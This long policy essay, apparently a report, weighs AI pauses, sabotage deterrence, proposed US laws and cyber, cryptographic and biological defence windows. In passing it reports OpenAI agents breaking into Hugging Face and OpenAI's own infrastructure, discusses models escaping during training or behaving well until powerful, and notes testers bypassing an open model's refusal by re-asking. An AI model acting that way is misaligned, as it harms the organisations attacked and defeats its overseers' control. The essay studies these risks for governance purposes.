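MIRI's researchers want the halt to last until the field has "justified confidence" that progress can continue without catastrophic risk, but they don't say what test would establish this. No ordinary trial would be conclusive, because the main danger is that a superintelligence might behave well until it was powerful enough not to. Political incentives could also distort the decision to resume, since a country that was behind when the halt began might be happy for it to go on forever.

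Restarting frontier training after a halt would be dangerous even if everyone agreed to it. During a one-year halt, factories might triple the world's stock of chips. If research had also continued, the first new training run could be a ninefold jump over the last one. Governments would need to limit the size of each increase as well as decide when training resumes.

### What has to exist before the alarm

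A treaty can take effect months or years after it is signed. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off from 1981 until December 1987, when they signed the INF Treaty, which eliminated a whole class of missiles. Inspectors were visiting sites by July 1988. Countries began signing the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, but it did not come into force until April 1997.

The times below are guesses, and they assume that governments want to cooperate.

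| Part of the off switch | Needed before the alarm? | Time to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Legal power to order a stop | Yes | Months, once legislators agree |
| Contacts between officials and developers, with drills | Yes | Weeks to months |
| Register of large chip clusters | Yes | Up to a year for declared sites, longer for hidden ones |
| Trained inspectors | Yes | About a year |
| Agreement between the United States and China | At least a draft | Months with a draft, years without one |
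| Limits on research | At least a draft | One to two years |
| Tamper-resistant chips | No, inspectors can do the job at first | Several years |
| Conditions for resuming | No, but agreeing on them beforehand would help | Unknown |

Governments can work on several of these at once, so preparing a halt from nothing might take one to two years. If everything marked "yes" already existed and a draft treaty was ready, they could probably freeze the largest training runs within weeks and negotiate the rest while the freeze held. Scher and colleagues similarly write that measures must be ready by the time world leaders are willing to act.

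Waiting also makes it harder to slow or halt AI development, because more chips will be in more places and better algorithms may let people train dangerous models with fewer chips. Scher and colleagues thought their treaty would have been technically sufficient in late 2025, but warned that later advances could make it less effective.

The United States already has a crude way to stop AI releases. According to Fortune, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full launch of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar capabilities. A government can therefore stop a product quickly under existing law, but these interventions didn't stop anyone from training the next model.

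### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed a way to restrain AI development that needs much less trust. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they predict that no major power will tolerate a rival's bid for AI dominance. If the rival succeeds, it can dominate everyone else, and if it loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger. Other states therefore have a reason to sabotage the project, and the threat of sabotage should deter the rival. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

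The sabotage could start with spying and covert interference with a training run. If that didn't work, a state might openly attack the project's computers or power supply, and as a last resort bomb its data centres.

The comparison with nuclear weapons fails on timing. A nuclear power can wait until it is attacked and then retaliate, because its submarines will survive. A state facing a rival's superintelligence project has to act before the project succeeds, since afterwards it may be unable to do anything. It therefore needs a milestone that it can recognise early enough to act.

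Deterrence requires the rival to recognise the same milestone. By the cost-loss rule, a state should attack once the chance that a project would give its rival dominance exceeds some threshold, say 25%. Suppose the state puts this chance at 40%, while the rival's leaders, who know how badly the project is going, put it at 10%. The leaders believe they are well below the threshold, so they carry on and are surprised by the attack. Deterrence fails here even though both sides are rational and neither wants a fight.

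The automation of AI research is the natural choice of milestone because it could quickly turn a small lead into a decisive one. But the companies closest to it define it in different ways and hold most of the evidence.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that MAIM is stable only if states can see into each other's projects and disrupt them. Both conditions probably hold while frontier training needs many thousands of chips, but this could change. Security also has to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model, yet weak enough for a rival government to watch the work and interfere. This may be feasible, since large states have far better spies than terrorists do. States could also agree to inspections, which would be more reliable than spying. A harder problem is that OpenAI's own staff missed the significance of what their agents were doing in the summer of 2026, and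 a foreign spy reading the same logs might have missed it too.

**Gradual progress makes a red line hard to set.** If a developer automates 5% more of its research each month, no single step looks worth a war. Defenders of MAIM can reply that deterrence has often worked without exact lines, and that a country unsure where the line is may keep well away from it. This is plausible for a cautious government, but one that believes it is losing the race will be tempted to test how far it can go, and companies may not be thinking about foreign red lines at all.

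**Would sabotage lead to war?** A state whose data centre has been attacked may retaliate, and some of these states have nuclear weapons. A successful attack also only delays the developer, which can keep copies of its work elsewhere, so the attacker may have to strike again. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree on a clear ladder of escalation and build data centres far from cities. They would also say the threat alone should usually be enough, and that an unrestrained race for dominance could end in war anyway.

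MIRI's researchers rated MAIM alongside three alternatives. "Light touch" means roughly the present situation, in which private companies develop AI with little government intervention.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| American national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
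| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings come from people who favour the halt, and the "low" rating assumes countries comply with it. A halt with widespread cheating would probably score much worse. But sabotage deserves its separate place in the table, distinct from the light touch, because a government that fears sabotage has a reason to accept inspections. MAIM may be most useful as an uncomfortable step towards a treaty.

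### The proposals of late 2026

Three bills in Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. The table compares them with two international proposals.

| Proposal | Trigger | Response | Who tests or judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Officials find a model dangerous | They can block it, but there are no binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations test |
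| MONITOR Act | A developer wants to release an advanced model | It needs approval first | Independent organisations test |
| SAFE AI Act | A developer wants to deploy a model, even internally, or a model poses an immediate danger | The model must meet safety standards, and officials can block or halt it | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Manchester Compact | None yet | Countries agree on four guardrails | Independent experts, still to be chosen |
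| OpenAI's capability limits | Thresholds that nobody has set yet | Developers show that their safeguards are sufficient before going further | Undecided |

MONITOR's approval requirement comes too late for some of the dangers of 2026, because OpenAI never intended to release the prototype most responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. SAFE would do better, since it requires tests before a company uses a model internally, but even those tests might come too late if a model escapes during training.

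SAFE is also the only one of the three bills that deals directly with pacing. Under it, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American testing institute, could require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Limiting the rate of growth would also help when development restarts after a halt, because developers would then be most tempted to advance in one very large step.

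*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the bill's emergency power as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". This power would apply almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months. Until then, officials could stop a model but would not have the evaluators who are supposed to tell them when to do so. AI time horizons would double five times in those 18 months at the pace METR currently measures.

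A smaller bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, could supply part of the missing trigger. It would direct CAISI to track how much AI systems contribute to building their successors, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. Federal evaluators could ask developers for internal figures, including estimates of how much work AI systems complete without human review. Congress could combine this with SAFE's pacing power, for instance by requiring a review whenever the share of unreviewed work passed a certain level. Neither bill seems to link the two.

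All of this depends on having enough competent staff. Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes this point about a similar plan for testing models before release, which would be only as effective as CAISI's ability to keep up with every frontier model. It adds that government testing might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, since there are only about five leading developers.

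Britain wants an international agreement before it passes its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the compact's four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents, independent experts can check their work, and AI is a force for good. Burnham calls AI that improves itself without human direction a dangerous tipping point. That would be an obvious trigger for action, but he hasn't said how anyone would recognise it or what countries would then have to do.

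The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. The institute has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The G20 is a reasonable place to start because it includes both the United States and China, but it cannot enforce what its members agree.

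OpenAI's plans have become more specific over the year. In July, Altman said that developers might have to pace themselves "to give ourselves enough time for society to harden" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). He and Pachocki have also called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. By November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were proposing capability thresholds that would apply to every developer (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). Downes' complaint that this amounts to no limits is fair while the thresholds are unspecified, but would be less fair if an outside body set them.

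Companies may be able to coordinate before any of these bills pass. Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst, suggests using the Defense Production Act, an American law that can protect companies from antitrust suits when they cooperate for national defence. Developers would jointly pay for outside testing and follow a common protocol for delays. Hammond admits this leaves China out, but thinks the American companies have to solve their own collective problem first. Since the law already exists, this is probably the quickest route to a joint pause in the United States.

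### Would rivals simply continue?

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. An agreement between the two countries that was not enforced in other countries might gain a couple of years. These figures are a good argument against a long halt by one country, but a much weaker one against a pause of a few weeks.

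Geoffrey Irving denies that AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by continuing no matter what the others do. He thinks the danger is now so great that each developer should stop even if the others don't, and that each one that stops makes it easier for the next to stop.

Whether he is right depends on how bad a catastrophe would be for the companies themselves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 30% if two companies both continue, 25% if only one does, and zero if neither does. Each company gains 1 by continuing and would lose *L* in a catastrophe.

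| Loss from a catastrophe (*L*) | If the rival continues | If the rival stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | Continue | Continue | A prisoner's dilemma, since both would be slightly better off if both stopped |
| 10 | Continue | Stop | Each will stop if it expects the other to |
| 30 | Stop | Stop | Each stops, whatever the other does |

Irving's view corresponds to the last row. In the middle row, the companies are in the same position as the people in the smoke-filled room, and an alarm that both trust could be enough to make them stop. An alarm could also move the companies to another row by persuading their managers that *L* is larger than previously thought. In August, Mowshowitz wasn't convinced that companies should stop alone, but he was much less sure that they shouldn't than he had been two weeks earlier.

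### Would research move out of sight?

If a law covers only model releases, companies can keep their best models internal and use them to build better ones. If one country restricts training, developers may move to another. A halt could also leave secret military projects as the only frontier research, with no outside testers.

The possibility of secret projects is a strong objection to badly designed rules. But a secret project still needs chips, electricity and talented staff, and the larger it is, the more people could report it. Secrecy would also cut it off from most other researchers. Small projects are much easier to hide, so a halt will become less reliable as training gets cheaper. This is a reason to prefer an early halt to a late one, but also to doubt that any halt could last for decades without increasingly strict controls.

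### Would people lose the benefits?

The losses from stopping depend mostly on how long the stop lasts. Ball's version of pacing would sacrifice little, because AI would still improve faster than it did in August 2026. Under MIRI's treaty, people could keep using existing AI, which can already do a great deal of useful work, but they might wait decades for anything much better. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would forgo beneficial capabilities, cost industry and investors money, and give up America's technological lead. People who would have lived longer with better medicines would lose the most.

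How much people gain from a delay depends on how they use it. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic researcher who signed the pacing letter, would use the time to understand how models work, build up independent auditors, investigate past incidents in depth, and prepare for biological attacks. A list like that would at least let officials check whether a pause was achieving anything, while a pause without one might only postpone the danger.

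### Would the emergency powers last?

Governments often keep powers they took in an emergency. Many surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act were due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress made most of them permanent in 2006 and kept extending others until 2020. Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and American presidents have kept renewing it for more than 45 years.

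AI makes this worry more serious than usual. A government that decides who may train advanced models could reserve the best ones for itself, and inspectors who monitor every large computer could learn much more than whether it is training AI. MIRI's researchers rate the risk of a lasting bad regime as medium even in the scenario they prefer.

Legislators usually keep a power from becoming permanent by giving it an expiry date. The draft of the Great American AI Act, a broad bill from which the FRONTIER Act grew, would have all its provisions on CAISI expire after three years, according to the Cato Institute. An expiry date suits a power to halt a particular model, which legislators can renew if they still need it. It suits a long treaty less well, because companies could wait for the treaty to lapse, and it could also end ordinary testing that threatens nobody's freedom. Legislators could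 instead let inspections and reporting continue, and require a public vote every year to keep any ban on training in force. This would make the ban less secure, but also harder to use as a route to permanent power.

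## Defence: using the time before dangerous capabilities spread

Defensive measures don't require a treaty, and many are worth having even if the alarm is false, but they take time. When one developer reaches a milestone, defenders can roughly estimate how much time they have left, because other developers usually reach the same ability within months, and eventually someone releases a model with it that anyone can download.

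### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, calls this period an "adaptation buffer" in her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She was replying to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang. Besides deterrence by sabotage, they had proposed keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists by tracking chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into models.

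Toner objects that although training the best model costs more each year, matching any given level of ability costs less. A terrorist who wants help with a known virus needs only a model that is good enough for that task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for a home computer catch up with the frontier within a year. If a nuclear bomb had needed less and less uranium over time, she argues, inspectors would have ended up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

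Toner would therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability for a while and use the time to build defences. Developers can create more time by waiting longer before releasing open versions, and testers can do so by getting better at predicting a dangerous ability before any model has it.

OpenAI calls the same period the "defender's window". In *The Defender's Window*, written after the break-in at Hugging Face, its president, Greg Brockman, is more optimistic than Toner. He thinks AI may eventually favour defenders, because models could learn to write extremely secure code and to prove mathematically that a program is secure. That seems plausible for new software, but most organisations run old software. OpenAI also sells the kind of tools that Brockman tells organisations to buy.

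### How long the window lasts

Most recent estimates put open models roughly half a year behind the best closed models at hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese open models for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model from nearly seven months earlier. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

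CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, also found that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind in hacking. In October, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind. The true lag may be longer than some tests suggest. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks of various abilities, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can train on public questions.

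Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. If open models lag by six or seven months, they matched it in October or November and will match Astra by spring 2027. But the past lag may not hold after a sudden jump. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large advances that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

The window is hard to reopen because once people have copies of a model, its developer can't withdraw it, monitor its use or repair its safeguards. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other model AISI tested, sometimes refused a hacking task, but the testers got round this by asking again. A full run of the simulated attack also cost less with an open model, at an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 compared with about $85 with Anthropic's models.

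Developers of open models can slightly lengthen the time before dangerous capabilities spread by delaying the release of weights. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary delay with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using their strongest hacking models. The delay gave Z.ai's security partners time to test the model, but it was far too short for most of the world to prepare.

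### Giving defenders a head start

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives trusted defenders early access to its Mythos models. The project had about 50 partners within weeks, and the Cloud Security Alliance says it later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. OpenAI similarly at first limited Astra's most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers.

OpenAI favours broader access to its models and Anthropic favours tighter control, according to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says*. OpenAI argues that attackers can already do real harm with mediocre models, so withholding good ones mostly hurts defenders. Anthropic's caution makes more sense for a model far ahead of anything attackers have, since a single dishonest partner or stolen password could end the defenders' head start.

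Safeguards can also hinder defenders, because a request to test a system for flaws looks much the same whether it comes from the system's owner or an attacker. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders found that leading models often refused to help them. OpenAI responded in August with GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive model for defenders it had vetted.

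Vetting tends to favour large organisations with security teams. OpenAI has tried to correct this with *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, a programme for operators of essential services, many of which have few staff and ageing systems. It started with American water utilities, electricity grids, local governments and community banks, and 93.5 The Lloyd reports that partner countries were to follow within weeks. OpenAI is also offering defenders $1 billion in credits for its *Daybreak* tools, which will help utilities find flaws, though people will still have to fix them.

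### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Firefox is the most encouraging case so far. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150 fixed 271 flaws that an early version of Mythos Preview found, whereas an earlier scan with Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 fixes. In April 2026 Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in all, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* credits more capable models and better filtering of their useless reports.

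Other projects fixed much less. Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May 22, that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month, and that checking, reporting and fixing them had become the bottleneck. Its public dashboard, quoted in Openwall (2026), showed that it had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects and knew of 97 (6%) that had been fixed.

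Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the programme a fantastic PR move, found the low number of repairs odd, and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. He also denied that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models. The low number is less surprising given that the programme was only weeks old and researchers often give a project 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. But volunteers maintain many of these projects, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write repairs. Anthropic has since said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it will gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them.

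Publishing a fix can help attackers, because the change to the code shows where the flaw was. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, the model Z.ai released after its two-week delay, had created working attacks from Firefox fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users. Each attack cost about $1,000. A project that publishes a fix on Monday and delivers it to users on Friday may therefore give attackers four days to exploit the flaw.

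A simple calculation shows when a longer window would help. Suppose owners start repairing their systems as soon as a closed model finds a flaw, and attackers can exploit it once an open model catches up *g* months later. If owners repair half of the remaining vulnerable systems every *r* months, the share still exposed when the open model catches up is 2^(−*g*/*r*).

| Time to repair half the systems | Exposed after 4 months | Exposed after 7 months | Exposed after 10 months |
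|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 2 months | 25% | 9% | 3% |
| 6 months | 63% | 45% | 31% |
| 2 years | 89% | 82% | 75% |

Browsers update themselves, so they belong near the top of the table, where a few extra months remove nearly all the exposure. Old industrial equipment belongs near the bottom, where even ten months make little difference. Papadatos, an AI safety specialist, makes a similar point in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, saying that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

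Owners of old systems need measures other than patching. OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* asks them to replace what they can and to put tested protections around anything they can't patch without interrupting an essential service. This could mean disconnecting a water pump's controls from the internet. In *Cyber chief* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) blames years of "tech on the cheap" for much of the exposure and wants organisations to invest urgently.

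The letter also asks organisations to share incidents and verified fixes, so that one organisation's work can protect many. This measure probably costs the least of those on the list, but an organisation that reports a break-in risks embarrassment and lawsuits while others get most of the benefit. The warning signs at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in would have helped Hugging Face if anyone had recognised and shared them. More than 100 companies joined the letter's warning that time was short, but the letter sets no deadlines by which to judge whether they acted on it.

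### The attacks of autumn 2026

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform hacking within months. By October the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than 1,000 flaws in a month. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported on November 3 that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation.

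Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were combining cheap open models, or access bought from illegal resellers, with software that security testers had built to probe their clients' networks. One such tool, Artex, was reportedly used to attack the European Commission in October.

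The NCSC found that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness. AI agents searched faster, more thoroughly and more cheaply than people, and could find in minutes a forgotten password or key that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years. The agency judged that established good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

This is good evidence that defence can work, though it also shows how little many organisations do with the time they have. The advice to update software and remove unused accounts is much older than Mythos Preview, so the victims had years to follow it. A stronger warning might have helped some of them, but others lacked the money or staff to act on it.

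The NCSC's judgement also covers only attacks it saw. Current AI agents are noisy and therefore easy to detect, but the agency warns that later tools may be built for stealth. David Chismon, one of its chief technology officers, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on.

Future attacks may also use weaknesses that nobody knows about yet. On December 1 the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) explains that two models had solved AISI's hardest simulated network, in which the testers had planted no flaw. The NCSC advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to install patches within hours. If open models stay as far behind as they are now, they might have this ability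 by mid-2027. Good practice would still limit the damage, for instance by keeping an intruder from moving between systems, but it would probably stop fewer attacks at the outset.

### The weaknesses in cryptography

Encryption protects bank transfers, private messages and software updates by relying on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of this mathematics while testing unreleased models. The companies said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public (Anthropic, 2026).

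Officials had known for months. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the two companies, and to a lesser extent Google, told the US National Security Agency (NSA) and CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The NSA publicly urged an immediate switch to stronger encryption on December 2.

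The public warning was somewhat muddled. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out that the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat", while a statement the same day from three agencies, including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat. Both could be true, since a serious danger need not be imminent, but the statements gave little help to people who wanted to know how fast to act.

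Even so, people had already prepared a response to this alarm, unlike most AI milestones. Cryptographers had spent years designing "post-quantum" encryption to withstand future quantum computers. NIST, the American standards agency, published the first standards in 2024, and governments set deadlines running to 2035 (Parekh, 2026, *AI's Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption's Door*). The new standards rely on different mathematics and aren't affected by the AI companies' findings, so organisations can start to switch without knowing the details of the weaknesses.

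Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to switch their own systems in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had previously planned. Organisations with fewer engineers will presumably need longer. Switching can't protect messages that attackers have already recorded in the hope of decrypting them later, so every month of delay adds to what they could eventually read.

*OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies have restricted access to their findings and won't publish their methods. Publishing a method would let attackers use it at once, while defenders would need months or years to replace the affected systems. But the companies also haven't named the affected algorithms, so system owners can't tell what to replace first. Bitcoin holders, for instance, don't know whether the mathematics behind its signatures is affected.

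Secrecy also relies on nobody else finding the weaknesses. They are in the mathematics itself, so another developer's model could discover them independently, and other researchers now know from the public warning that there is something to find.

The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei also reported a request to pause, though it was unclear whether all the companies complied. He wrote that some intelligence officials feared China would steal the work. The NSA pushed back on such accounts on December 8 (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

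The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. Cryptographers trust a system because many capable people have tried to break it and failed. Goldwasser adds that nobody can assume discoveries will stay in one country or a few companies. EconoTimes' *Goldwasser Urges Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances* (2026) reports that she doesn't think the findings show current encryption is failing.

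Suppose, with invented numbers, that a foreign developer will find a weakness in 18 months and that replacing the affected systems takes 15. If American researchers find the weakness now, defenders will finish three months before the foreign developer finds it, but if the Americans first pause for six months, defenders will finish three months after. Goldwasser's argument is strong in cases like this, where defenders won't act until somebody finds the weakness.

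The case for developing attacks on the old encryption is weaker once people have been warned and a replacement exists. A finished attack would then do little for defenders beyond persuading those who haven't yet switched, and it would be well worth stealing. The NSA could reasonably want to limit that work while encouraging attempts to break the new standards, since a weakness in them would mean people were switching to something unsafe.

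### Why biology is harder

Biological defences take longer to build than most software repairs. Toner's examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment, and monitoring for outbreaks, though she cautions that she isn't an expert in biosecurity.

A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, but vaccines take much longer. The first COVID vaccines were authorised about 11 months after the virus's genome was published, which was exceptionally fast, and much of the world waited far longer for doses. Researchers have worked on a universal flu vaccine for decades without success. A six-month window is enough to buy masks and tighten the rules on DNA orders, but not to develop and distribute a new vaccine.

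The window for some biological abilities may already be closing. Toner judged in 2025 that the window had opened for the ability to help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had said its models were "on the cusp" of having it. In May of that year, about 19 months ago, Anthropic couldn't rule out a similar danger from Claude Opus 4. If open models catch up in biology as quickly as they do in hacking, they have had ample time to do so. Biology may differ, though. AISI says its hacking results allow no conclusions about other abilities, and developers of open models could leave dangerous biology out of the training data.

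Attackers are slower in biology too, because someone with a helpful model still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. A DNA supplier could therefore stop an attack that the model's developer never saw. Such physical checks matter more as models spread because, as Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* points out, nobody can monitor misuse or enforce safeguards when a capable model runs on a user's own hardware.

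Governments can start on most of this work without waiting for an AI milestone. Masks and air filters help against new airborne viruses, and the risk of a natural pandemic would justify much of the expense even if no terrorist ever used AI.

### Should resilience come first?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan think it should. Their case builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, in which Narayanan and Kapoor argued that developers can't reliably stop misuse through the model itself. A model that writes a persuasive email lacks the context to determine whether the user will send it to customers or scam victims. Email filters and banks have more of that context, so they are better placed to stop the scam.

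Resilience also works when forecasts are wrong, since better backups help a hospital whether the attacker is a superhuman AI or an amateur hacker. It doesn't require every developer to obey the same rule, or give a government control over who may build AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* notes that nuclear nonproliferation has required a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Even then, it was only partly enforceable, and only because weapons depend on enriched uranium. A model that people have already downloaded has no equivalent bottleneck.

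The NCSC's findings support this case, because ordinary security would have stopped most of the autumn's AI-assisted attacks. But they don't show that resilience should take priority over slowing AI, because the two can complement each other. In the repair model above, if owners take two months to repair half their systems, lengthening the lag from four months to seven cuts the share of systems still exposed from 25% to 9%. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) takes this more moderate view, treating adaptation as a crucial complement to measures that change what AI can do.

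Toner also accepts that her strategy could fail. If AI advances fast enough to create several new threats within a few years, along with economic disruption and international crises, she doesn't "particularly like our chances". A new technique could also make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would leave defenders almost no time to prepare.

Adaptation helps least against the loss of control over AI. The strategy assumes that an ability becomes dangerous mainly when it spreads, which gives defenders time to prepare with the best models. If the first model with an ability is itself the danger, defenders may not have that time. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face before any outsider had access to the prototype that was most responsible, and they got through part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure on the way.

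Defence can still help against an escaped model that is only moderately capable. Better-protected computers would give it fewer places to copy itself. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model, to help defend itself during the break-in. But the agents in that break-in were far from superintelligent. Toner is much less confident that people could adapt to machines more capable than themselves, because they have long experience of powerful tools falling into the wrong hands but none of such machines.

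People need to prepare for that danger before developers build the model, and only slowing or halting development can give them more time. Toner therefore thinks some of the controls she rejects as a defence against terrorists could be useful here. Limits on chip exports can't stop somebody from running an old model on eight chips in a basement, but they could reduce the number of groups able to build the huge computing clusters that frontier training needs.
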